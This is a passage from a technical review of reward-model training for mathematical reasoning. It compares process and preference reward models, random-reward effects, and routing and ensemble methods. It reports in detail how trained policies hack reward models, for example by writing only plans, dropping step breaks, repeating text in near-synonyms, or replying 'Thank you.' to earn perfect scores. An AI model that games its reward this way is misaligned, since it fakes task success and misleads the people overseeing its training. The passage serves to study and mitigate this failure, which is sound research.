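In one of their training examples, the policy wrote three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then six solution steps with errors, which scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. The three planning steps therefore receive 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step receives a negative value, so training makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Under the weakest-step rule, all nine steps lose probability, and the first wrong step loses the most in the smooth version.

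Cheng and colleagues tested both rules by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Before this training, the model averaged 39.5% on five sets of competition problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30% by step 80. With the weakest-step rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked answers alone.

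However, every run that relied on the process reward model alone ended in hacking. In the main experiment this happened at training step 270, when the reward rose sharply and accuracy fell. A possible reason is that this reward model scores each step without using the steps that follow, so deleting the solution leaves the planning scores unchanged. In the nine-step example, deleting the solution would raise the sum only from 2.54 to 2.71, but it would raise the lowest score from −0.70 to 0.75. The weakest-step rule removes the reward for padding, but a policy that often makes mistakes can still increase its reward by not attempting a solution.

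The policies learned three ways to avoid solving problems step by step:

- **Planning only.** Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, a policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated anything. This happened with summed scores.
- **A single step.** The training program splits a response into steps at blank lines. An early version of the method unintentionally penalised responses with more steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example it put a long, wrong geometry solution into a single step. It gave the length of a median as √545, when the correct length is 30.
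- **No steps.** The policy answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues say that this is how training on the process reward model alone always ended.

Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse into empty responses and raised the average from 49.3% to 53.3%. Almost all of that improvement comes from one small test set, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four sets, the process reward model alone, checked answers alone and the combination all averaged between 45% and 46%. The combination also beat the next-best method by 2 to 3 points with two other starting models, so it probably improves accuracy a little, but its clearer benefit is that it kept training stable.

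A policy could collapse into repetition even when some answers were checked. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in one run, some long, repetitive responses ended with the correct answer and received full credit. Training collapsed within five steps of the first such response. Giving no credit to responses that a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program did not detect.

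The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites another method, PAPO, whose developers also saw hacking and collapse when they trained on process rewards alone.

### High rewards with almost no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first examined two process reward models without training a policy. They edited existing solutions or the accompanying questions and recorded how the score changed. Some edits preserved the reasoning, and others should have lowered the score. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

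| Edit | Skywork, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Use more words | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Substitute a different question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |

Changes in wording have little effect on either model. Most of the harmful edits also have little effect on Skywork, while Qwen detects changed numbers and unfounded assumptions much more often. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, changing the numbers has a larger effect than removing the question.

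The averages for a different question are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which says that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen largely misses it. A small drop is not always an error by the reward model, because a solution that starts with a low score cannot fall far, and an unfounded assumption may leave the rest of the reasoning intact. Qwen's score drops by 0.85 when the numbers no longer match, so for Qwen, Tiwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that current process reward models detect fluency and do not verify reasoning.

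Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. In one run, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's score for the last step, which estimates the chance of success. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

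In the other run, they used the Qwen model and took the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy gave the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response's only step contains no mathematical error, so it gets a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues' policies exploited the weakest-step rule in the same way. The Qwen model had done better on most of the edited solutions, but that did not prevent this failure, because none of the edits tested whether a response solves the problem.

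Tiwari and colleagues' choice of policy and problems made failure more likely. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the reward model can favour correct solutions only if the policy produces some. If a policy succeeds in 3% of its attempts, 78% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one, and the differences in score within those groups must come from something other than correctness. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems and a larger policy that had been trained on mathematics, and its accuracy rose by almost ten points before hacking began. A stronger policy might also have improved at first in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

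To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve the 2025 AIME problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for the untrained policy
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing

Training added 0.395 (0.641 − 0.246), and rephrasing removed 0.169 (0.641 − 0.472) of this. That is 42.8%, which matches the paper's figure of 43%.

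This is a rough estimate of how much style contributed. Tiwari and colleagues did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so some of the drop could come from the rephrasing itself. The earlier edits suggest that this effect is small, about 0.02, but those tests used the larger Skywork model and other solutions. The 57% of the gain that survived does not necessarily come from better reasoning, because rephrasing keeps the number and order of the steps, and a policy can exploit those too.

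## What happened when preference reward models were used on reasoning tasks

Researchers can only find out how a preference reward model affects mathematical ability by training a policy with it and checking the policy's answers. Nguyen and colleagues did this with four reward models on the same problems. Most of the other evidence comes from companies' accounts of how they trained their language models, which often describe a failed experiment in a sentence or two, without figures.

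### Four reward models on school mathematics

Nguyen and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned on human-written responses. They trained it with DPO for ten rounds, using pairs drawn from 30 responses per prompt and ranked by one of the reward models. They also added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the higher-ranked response. They tested the policies on GSM8K, MMLU and StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

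| Reward model used in training | GSM8K | Change on GSM8K | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 69.43 | | 80.41 | 65.66 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 68.91 | −0.52 | 80.23 | 65.74 |
| Eurus-7B-KTO | 71.13 | +1.70 | 81.15 | 66.26 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 73.07 | +3.64 | 84.79 | 67.53 |
| Zephyr-7B-Alpha | 73.16 | +3.73 | 84.29 | 67.15 |

Training on OLMo's scores did not meaningfully improve the policy on any of the three tests. Its GSM8K score fell by half a point, or about five problems in a test set of 1,000, which is too little to count as harm. The best reward model beat the worst by 4.25 points. That gap is probably real, because five repeats of the Zephyr run with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points, but the researchers ran each of the other three reward models only once.

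OLMo-7B-Instruct and Zephyr both learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, so a lack of mathematics in that dataset cannot explain why one helped and the other didn't. They started from different language models, and Malik and colleagues' results also suggest that the base model matters more than the preference data.

None of this shows reward hacking, because the researchers did not plot reward against accuracy during training. OLMo's result is what we would expect if the score had little relation to correctness.

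The scoring method also limits how far the results generalise. All four reward models were implicit, and the score was the total log-probability of the response, without subtracting a reference model's log-probability or dividing by length. Every extra token lowers this total, so the shorter of two equally fluent solutions scores higher. At an average of −0.2 per token, a 100-token solution scores −20 and a 150-token one scores −30. Many preference reward models with a separate scoring layer favour longer responses instead, and they might have done better or worse on the same problems.

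### Mathematics prompts in a general preference stage

Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade in stages, and the first stage of reinforcement learning used their 72-billion-parameter preference reward model. The reward model's training data included pairs on science and programming as well as general chat. Even so, in early experiments, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2% when this stage included mathematics prompts. They removed the mathematics and competitive programming prompts and left both subjects to later stages that check answers or run code.

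A 2% drop amounts to less than one of the test's 30 problems. Wang and colleagues normally averaged scores over 64 attempts per problem on this test, which would still leave a sampling error of up to about one point in each score. They don't report the number of runs or what happened to the reward. The policy may have exploited the reward model, its scores may have been uninformative and wasted training steps, or the drop may be partly due to chance.

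They saw worse results when they used prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Training often became unstable and sometimes collapsed, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards. They then drew the prompts for this stage from the reward model's own preference data, so the prompts matched its training data, though the responses may still differ from those it was trained on. They also tried to make the reward model more sensitive to mistakes by adding subtly wrong answers written by strong language models to its training data, but this did not work.

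### Better mathematics without mathematics prompts

After Wang and colleagues removed the mathematics prompts from the preference stage, the stage improved mathematics scores in all three models they trained. Each cell below gives the score after the stage and how much the stage changed it. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. Arena-Hard contains difficult open-ended requests, and a language model judges the responses. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions about things like length and format.

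| Test | 8B, reasoning only | 8B, with or without reasoning | 14B, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.4 (+2.6) | 86.1 (+2.5) | 88.4 (+1.5) |
| AIME 2025 | 75.1 (+3.5) | 75.0 (+2.2) | 81.8 (+0.7) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.3 (+10.6) | 67.2 (+10.5) | 72.3 (+9.2) |
| Arena-Hard | 89.9 (+18.2) | 90.1 (+20.1) | 93.1 (+19.2) |
| IFEval | 45.5 (−20.8) | 50.1 (−20.7) | 56.2 (−12.4) |

The 0.7 gain on AIME 2025 could be noise, but all six AIME results went up, and the improvement in programming was large. A preference reward model can therefore help with reasoning even when a developer doesn't trust it to score reasoning problems.

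The preference reward model could improve mathematics results without judging mathematics. Wang and colleagues observed that the policies became less repetitive and used fewer tokens on simple questions. When a policy reasoned before answering, the reward model was normally given only the final summary. If the policy didn't finish reasoning within the 12,000-token limit, the reward model was given the unfinished text instead and typically scored it low. This training stage therefore rewarded policies for reaching an answer within the limit, which also helps on competition problems.

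The fall on IFEval is much larger than any effect on mathematics in these experiments. Wang and colleagues say this happened because the prompts in the preference stage overlapped in meaning with those in IFEval, and because the reward model favoured qualities that people like in a response, which can conflict with a strict constraint. For example, a fuller answer of five sentences may score higher even if the user asked for exactly three. Most of the dedicated reward models on RewardBench 2 also scored lowest on precise instructions.

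This resembles the failure that developers fear in mathematics, because the reward model scored a kind of prompt it judges badly and the policy got worse at those prompts. Further training, including a stage that rewarded the policies for following checkable instructions, reversed the damage, and the finished models scored between 81.9 and 90.2 on IFEval.

### Smaller reward models and longer training

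Wang and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy, AceReason-Nemotron, with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smallest. On programming tests, the difference was within 1%.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model had ranked 95.6% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, against 98.4% for the largest, so the benchmark gave little indication of how differently the two would behave in training. The reward from the small model rose mainly because the policy wrote longer responses, whereas response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest model. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the small model also lost much of its lead once the judges corrected for style. These results are evidence of reward hacking on general prompts. The same policy also did worse in mathematics, but this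 does not show that the reward model misjudged mathematical solutions, because the training recipe excluded mathematics prompts.

Training against the small reward model also tended to collapse. To delay this, the researchers averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so that long responses no longer counted for more. They also standardised each reward within its group and applied the tanh function, which limited it to a range from −1 to 1. A response one standard deviation above the mean then receives 0.76 and one two standard deviations above receives 0.96, so an outlier has little extra influence. They kept a small KL penalty throughout. The table gives the best checkpoint of each run before it collapsed.

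| Method | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 64.58 | 52.55 |
| Averaging within responses | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 65.99 | 53.23 |
| Limited rewards as well | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 65.05 | 51.20 |

Stable training lasted nearly three times as long, but the policy did not become better at mathematics. Between steps 550 and 950 in the last two rows, the ordinary Arena-Hard score rose by 2.1 points, while the style-corrected score fell by 0.8 and AIME 2025 by 2.0. This is consistent with the longer run having learned style at the expense of substance, but the differences are small and come from single checkpoints, so they are weak evidence.

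With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures. A policy trained without them scored 75.03 on AIME 2025, compared with 73.80 for one trained with them. Using a better reward model improved mathematics performance more than applying these measures with a worse one.

### A helpfulness reward and falling programming performance

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training its reasoning model, contains the best-known curve of this kind. During training, the average score from a helpfulness reward model rises while performance on programming-contest problems from Codeforces falls. DeepSeek's researchers call this reward hacking. They published the curve without a table of figures or details of the run.

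The reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, none of them to reasoning questions. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the data set to avoid length bias, the most familiar shortcut. A policy could therefore still lose reasoning ability after they had dealt with that bias.

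The cause of the loss is less clear. DeepSeek's main recipe rewards the policy on reasoning prompts by checking the answer or the code, and uses the helpfulness model to score only general prompts. If the run in the curve followed that recipe, the reward model never scored programming responses. The policy may have learned habits on general prompts that made its programming worse, or it may have lost some skill while training on something else. The curve would show a preference score misleading the policy on code only if the reward model also scored programming responses.

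DeepSeek's researchers responded by adding general prompts and preference rewards only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. They used no learned reward model for mathematics or code, because they had observed that policies tend to hack such models in large-scale training. They also wanted to avoid retraining the reward model.

### One reward model with different prompts

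Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe similar problems at Amazon in September 2026. They had already trained their 106-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, programming, instruction following and tool use. In the last stage, they trained it with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, and compared different sources of prompts.

HelpSteer3, which covers general questions, science, programming and several languages, gave the worst match. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that the reward model could not score responses to these prompts reliably. The slow rise makes hacking a less plausible explanation than for DeepSeek's curve, since a policy that finds an easy exploit usually raises its reward quickly. A noisy score could also disrupt existing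 skills without giving the policy much to exploit.

Training on prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, also damaged the policy at first, most visibly in programming and instruction following. Chang and colleagues then removed about a third of the examples, which had empty or otherwise defective responses. Training on the remaining 75,815 prompts with a length penalty raised the policy's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 85.0% to 83.75%, a loss of less than half a problem, and its score on AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0%. A preference reward can thus greatly improve a policy's writing without noticeably hurting its mathematics, at least over the 29 iterations used here.

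Wang and colleagues also used prompts from HelpSteer3, and their policies improved at reasoning. Their reward model was nine times larger and had been trained on the same collection, and they had excluded mathematics and competitive programming. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and so could the order of training, because their policies had not yet been through reinforcement learning on mathematics and had more to gain. The two results are at least consistent with the idea that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model cause much of the harm.

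### A contrasting case in medicine

Training on a reward model's scores can also work nearly as well as training on checked answers. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess clinical trials for flaws that could bias their results. The model's average accuracy on three test sets rose from 35.0% to 57.7% when the reward came from checking its answers, and to 54.7% when it came from a process reward model for medicine. Both training runs also rewarded correct formatting.

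On multiple-choice medical questions, training on checked answers improved average accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7%. The policy trained on the process reward model gave unparsable or inconclusive answers, so Pronesti and colleagues list no accuracy for it. This could be another case of hacking, but unparsable answers do not by themselves show what the policy had learned to exploit. The two versions also used different training algorithms. The algorithm used with the process reward model took into account only the ranking of the responses, whereas the other used the size of the reward.

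### Random rewards can raise mathematics scores too

Some language models improve on mathematical tests even when they are trained with random rewards, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that a reward model can judge mathematics. A review of the evidence in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A developer who tested a useless reward model this way, without a control, might have concluded that it was about three quarters as good as checking the answers.

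Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with the same training, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

The first concerns clipping, a limit in the training algorithm. PPO and many versions of GRPO stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. Random rewards push a response's probability up about as often as down, but for likely tokens the limit blocks only the downward pushes. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would exceed 1, so its upward pushes are never blocked. Its downward pushes are blocked once the probability falls below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, and both can apply. On balance, tokens that were already likely become more likely. If the policy's usual approach to a problem is a good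 one, as code-like reasoning may be for Qwen2.5-Math, strengthening it can raise accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes how updates from clipped random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are and use no information in the reward.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed the second explanation, contamination, meaning that test problems were in the model's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test set released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems. Random rewards might therefore help a model recall answers it has already seen.

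Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. Qwen's official chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and training mostly restored it to the level the model could already reach without that format.

To rule out memorization, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which were given only for wrong answers, quickly destroyed the model's ability. This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards on competition problems. Those problems differ from long calculations in other ways besides whether the model has seen them before.

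*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same sign of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. It also reports that, after training on spurious rewards, there was a slight improvement on LiveMathBench that memorisation does not seem to explain.

The third explanation is that strong models improve under almost any reward. Its supporters argue that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from a later stage, on the same responses with the same random rewards. The two checkpoints had different outcomes over 16 pairs of runs, which provides some support for the idea that the effect depends on the model being trained. Random rewards that happened to favor good responses cannot explain the difference,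 because both checkpoints received the same rewards.

These findings affect some of the results above more than others. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3 models, so memorised problems are a concern for older tests, but their policies also improved on AIME 2025, where random rewards had little effect. They also updated the policy only once for each batch of responses, so the limit on changes in probability never took effect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a Llama model, which is reassuring, but they used a different algorithm from the one in most random-reward experiments. Their winning responses could have helped simply by giving the policy more of its own solutions to learn from. Neither group reports a run that replaced the reward model's choices with random ones.

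### Direct evidence and the missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on mathematics using a reward model trained only on creative writing. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model comes close because its training data contained no reasoning questions, but that data covered general requests, and the model may never have scored mathematics or code.

The clearest case of a preference reward model lowering a policy's accuracy on reasoning tasks is Yu and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, which did not train the policy. They used a chat reward model to pick the best of n answers, and accuracy eventually fell as n grew, moderately on GSM8K but almost to zero on BigBench-Hard.

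There also appears to be no estimate of how often such hacking happens in practice. Developers have made it rarer by avoiding this use of preference reward models, as Wang and colleagues and DeepSeek did. They tend to publish their best checkpoint, which hides any later decline. The rate would also depend on the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after being primed to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

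The table compares the main results. Accuracy changes are in percentage points except where two values are given. The last row, from Tiwari and colleagues, is for comparison because their reward model scored mathematical steps, not general preferences.

| Setting | Optimiser | Change in reward | Change in accuracy | Was hacking shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: chat reward model, GSM8K | Best-of-n | Rises with n | 79.3% at best, 71.5% at n = 512 | Yes |
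| Yu and colleagues: same reward model, BigBench-Hard | Best-of-n | Rises with n | 17.3% at best, 1.7% at n = 512 | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues: OLMo scores, GSM8K | DPO | Not reported | −0.5 | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Zephyr scores, GSM8K | DPO | Not reported | +3.7 | No |
| Wang and colleagues: mathematics prompts included | GRPO | Not reported | About −2 on AIME 2025 | No |
| Wang and colleagues: mathematics prompts removed | GRPO | Not reported | +0.7 to +3.5 on AIME 2025; −12.4 to −20.8 on IFEval | No, though the IFEval result is suggestive |
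| Wang and colleagues: 7B reward model | GRPO | Rose through longer responses | About 3 lower on AIME 2025 than with the 72B model | Yes on general prompts, not on mathematics |
| *DeepSeek-R1*: helpfulness reward | Reinforcement learning | Rose | Fell on Codeforces, no figures | Reported by the developers, cause unclear |
| Chang and colleagues: HelpSteer3 prompts | Reinforcement learning | Rose slowly | Fell in scientific reasoning, no figures | No |
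| Chang and colleagues: filtered HH-RLHF prompts | GRPO | No figures | −1.25 on AIME 2024, 0 on AIME 2025 | No |
| Tiwari and colleagues: Skywork process reward model, AIME 2024 | GRPO | About 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above 3% to 4% | Yes |

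## Choosing, combining or broadening reward models

A developer whose reward model judges mathematics badly can still use learned scores by changing the model or models that produce them. Researchers have tried switching between several reward models during training, combining several models' scores, and training one reward model to judge more domains.

### Switching between reward models

LASeR treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In LASeR, each reward model is a machine, and Nguyen and colleagues use four of them. A training step has five parts:

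1. The policy reads a batch of 16 prompts. The vector it computes at the last token of a prompt serves as that prompt's embedding, and the average of the 16 embeddings, c, summarises the batch.
2. An algorithm called LinUCB picks the reward model k with the highest value of c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c).
3. The policy writes responses to each prompt, and the program uses the chosen reward model's scores to build preference pairs.
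4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO.
5. The bandit receives a payout r, which is the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It adds ccᵀ to A_k and rc to b_k, then recalculates θ_k as A_k⁻¹b_k.

The first term in the formula predicts the bandit's reward from earlier batches with similar embeddings. The second is a bonus, scaled by the constant α, for reward models the bandit has rarely tried on such batches.

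In the simplest case, c is always the number 1, α is 1, A starts at 1 and b starts at 0. Suppose the bandit has used one reward model eight times, with an average payout of 0.6. Then A is 9 and b is 4.8, so the predicted payout is 0.53, the bonus is 0.33 and the total is 0.87. Another reward model has an average payout of 0.5 over three uses. Its predicted payout is 0.375, but its bonus is 0.5, so its total is 0.875 and the bandit tries it next.

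The table compares LASeR with other ways of using the same four reward models. It gives the average accuracy of the trained Llama-3-8B policies on GSM8K, MMLU and StrategyQA.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before preference training | 71.83 |
| One reward model throughout, average over the four | 73.62 |
| Average of the four scores | 73.65 |
| Weighted average, with weights learned during training | 74.05 |
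| Classifier trained on RewardBench picks the reward model | 74.60 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.74 |
| Zephyr, the best of the four on RewardBench | 74.87 |
| Reward models in a fixed sequence | 74.95 |
| Qwen, the best of the four in hindsight | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the four reward models agree most | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 76.32 |

LASeR beats score averaging by 2.67 points and Zephyr by 1.45, but its lead over Qwen is only 1.19. Random switching also beats score averaging, by about 1.1 points, so part of LASeR's advantage may come from not averaging. (Random switching had 25 rounds of training, however, and most other methods had 10.)

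Most of these results come from single runs. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the methods with five random seeds, LASeR averaged 74.95% on GSM8K, against 73.65% for the agreement method and 73.10% for Zephyr. These gaps are several times larger than the variation between seeds. On MMLU, LASeR led the agreement method by 0.25 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

The experiment closest to training one model on both stories and mathematics used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers trained one policy on prompts for creative writing, analysis, coding, factual questions and mathematics. On creative prompts, LASeR used OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen. On mathematical prompts, it used Qwen about half the time and OLMo and Eurus sparingly. These choices match the reward models' strengths on RewardBench, which the bandit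 had no access to.

The researchers made this easier by putting only one category of prompt in each batch. In a mixed batch, LASeR would average the embeddings of story and mathematics prompts and score both with the same reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the LASeR policy's responses beat those of the policy trained with Zephyr 56% of the time and those of the policy trained on averaged scores 73% of the time. These win rates cover all five categories and measure preference, so they don't show whether more of the mathematical answers were correct.

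On the three reasoning tests, matching the reward model to the prompt seems to have mattered little. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompt, and its average works out to 76.39%, which matches LASeR's within error. All three tests reward correct answers, so the same reward models probably suit most of their prompts. LASeR's gain also transferred poorly to harder problems. After training on GSM8K, the LASeR policy solved 31.67% of MATH problems and the Zephyr policy solved 31.54%.

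### Does a low training loss mean good preferences?

LASeR favours reward models whose preferences give a low training loss, whether or not those preferences are right. The loss is low when the policy easily learns to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. A reward model that always preferred the shorter solution would be easy to learn from, even if shorter solutions were no more often correct. On reasoning tasks, the loss also includes a term that is low when the policy already gives the preferred responses a high probability, which favours reward models that agree with the policy. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a similar bias towards reward models built from the same language model as the policy.

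Rewarding the bandit for lower loss could encourage reward hacking. If the policy discovers a feature that one reward model overrates, that model's preferences become easy to predict, the loss drops and the bandit picks the model more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite reward hacking as a reason not to rely on a single reward model, but they do not track reward and quality during training, so their results do not show whether switching models prevents it. When they added random noise to the scores, accuracy at one noise level fell by 0.55 points with LASeR and by 1.6 points with the fixed sequence. This shows some robustness to uninformative scores, but a policy cannot exploit random noise, so the test does not measure robustness to reward hacking.

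They justify using the loss by arguing that the policy can already tell good responses from bad ones to some extent, so correct preferences should be easier to learn. As evidence, they compared the log-probabilities that Llama-3-8B gave to the better and worse responses in RewardBench. The differences were mostly close to zero, with a slight lean towards the better response.

The LASeR paper also tested a bandit reward equal to the correctness of the winning response minus that of the losing one. Average accuracy was 73.87%, about 2.4 points below LASeR with its usual reward based on training loss. This is weak evidence that training loss is a better guide than correctness, because something other than the choice of reward models probably went wrong in this run. The policy scored 65.46% on MMLU, lower than with any of the four reward models used alone, but even a bandit that always picked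 the worst of the four should have roughly matched training with that model alone.

### Choosing a reward model for each pair

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, report that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Their alternative, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses, based on the responses as well as the prompt.

BayesianRouter also starts with some knowledge of the reward models' strengths. Wu and Lu ran four small reward models on 50,402 pairs with known preferences and recorded which models ranked each pair correctly. They trained a language model with 135 million parameters to predict these results from the text. It produces a vector h for each pair and a weight vector for each reward model, and a higher product of the two means the reward model is more likely to rank the pair correctly.

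These weight vectors are the starting point for choosing reward models during policy training. For each reward model, BayesianRouter keeps a normal distribution over possible weight vectors. It uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one vector from each distribution, multiplies it by h, and uses the reward model with the highest result. The draws vary more for a reward model with few past uses, so it is still chosen occasionally. BayesianRouter again scores each choice by the negative DPO loss, but measures it relative to the batch average so that a reward model is not penalized for being given a hard batch.

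Wu and Lu used a different policy and different reward models from Nguyen and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, and the win rate against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2. It also gives the share of labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 that each method ranked correctly in a separate experiment. All figures are percentages.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs ranked correctly |
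|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 67.63 | 54.29 | 50.00 | |
| Random choice | 73.46 | 56.07 | 58.39 | 84.48 |
| LASeR | 74.00 | 56.35 | 60.50 | 85.54 |
| Majority vote of the four | 74.22 | 56.71 | 60.75 | 85.64 |
| Best single reward model in each column | 74.53 | 57.03 | 61.86 | 87.65 |
| BayesianRouter | 75.66 | 57.39 | 63.23 | 88.23 |

LASeR did worse than the best single reward model in every column and on the paper's two other benchmarks, although it had beaten all four single models in Nguyen and colleagues' own experiments. One possible reason is that Wu and Lu's reward models were closer in quality, so there was less to gain from choosing well. Used alone, they gave GSM8K accuracies within 1.8 points of each other, compared with 4.25 points for Nguyen and colleagues' four. BayesianRouter also beat the best single model on GSM8K by only about 15 of the 1,319 test problems.

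The last column shows how much better the choices could be. Wu and Lu kept only pairs that at least one of the four reward models ranked correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. BayesianRouter beat the best single model by 0.58 points, less than 5% of the possible 12.35-point gain.

The same experiment gives better evidence that training loss contains information about which reward model is right. Without its prior knowledge, BayesianRouter ranked 85.68% of pairs correctly, only 1.2 points more than choosing a reward model at random. In another version, Wu and Lu computed the loss under all four reward models and rewarded the bandit when the loss under its chosen model was no higher than the average of the four. Accuracy rose to 87.72%, but matching the best single model this way required scoring every pair with all four models.

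A developer who knows the domain of each prompt may not need a router. On the mathematics pairs, the best single reward model was right 90.05% of the time, while the 135-million-parameter predictor, used alone as a router, was right 86.83% of the time. Across the five domains, the predictor beat the best single model only on factuality. A fixed reward model for each domain would have been simpler and usually more accurate, although choosing each one requires labelled examples.

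The same kind of shift that harms reward models also harms the predictor. It beat the best single reward model by almost 9 points on new pairs from one of the collections it was trained on, but by only 0.3 points on RewardBench 2.

### Combining the scores of similar models

An ensemble scores every response with several reward models and combines the results. In one of the first studies of ensembles for RLHF, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

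- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, called worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, called uncertainty-weighted optimisation

An invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5 shows how the rules differ.

| Solution | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Wrong, overrated by one model | 5, 1, 1 | 2.33 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
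| Wrong, overrated by all three | 5, 4.5, 5 | 4.83 | 4.5 | 4.81 |

If one of the three reward models overrates a wrong solution, the mean still ranks that solution first, while the other two rules reject it. If all three models overrate it, every rule ranks it first.

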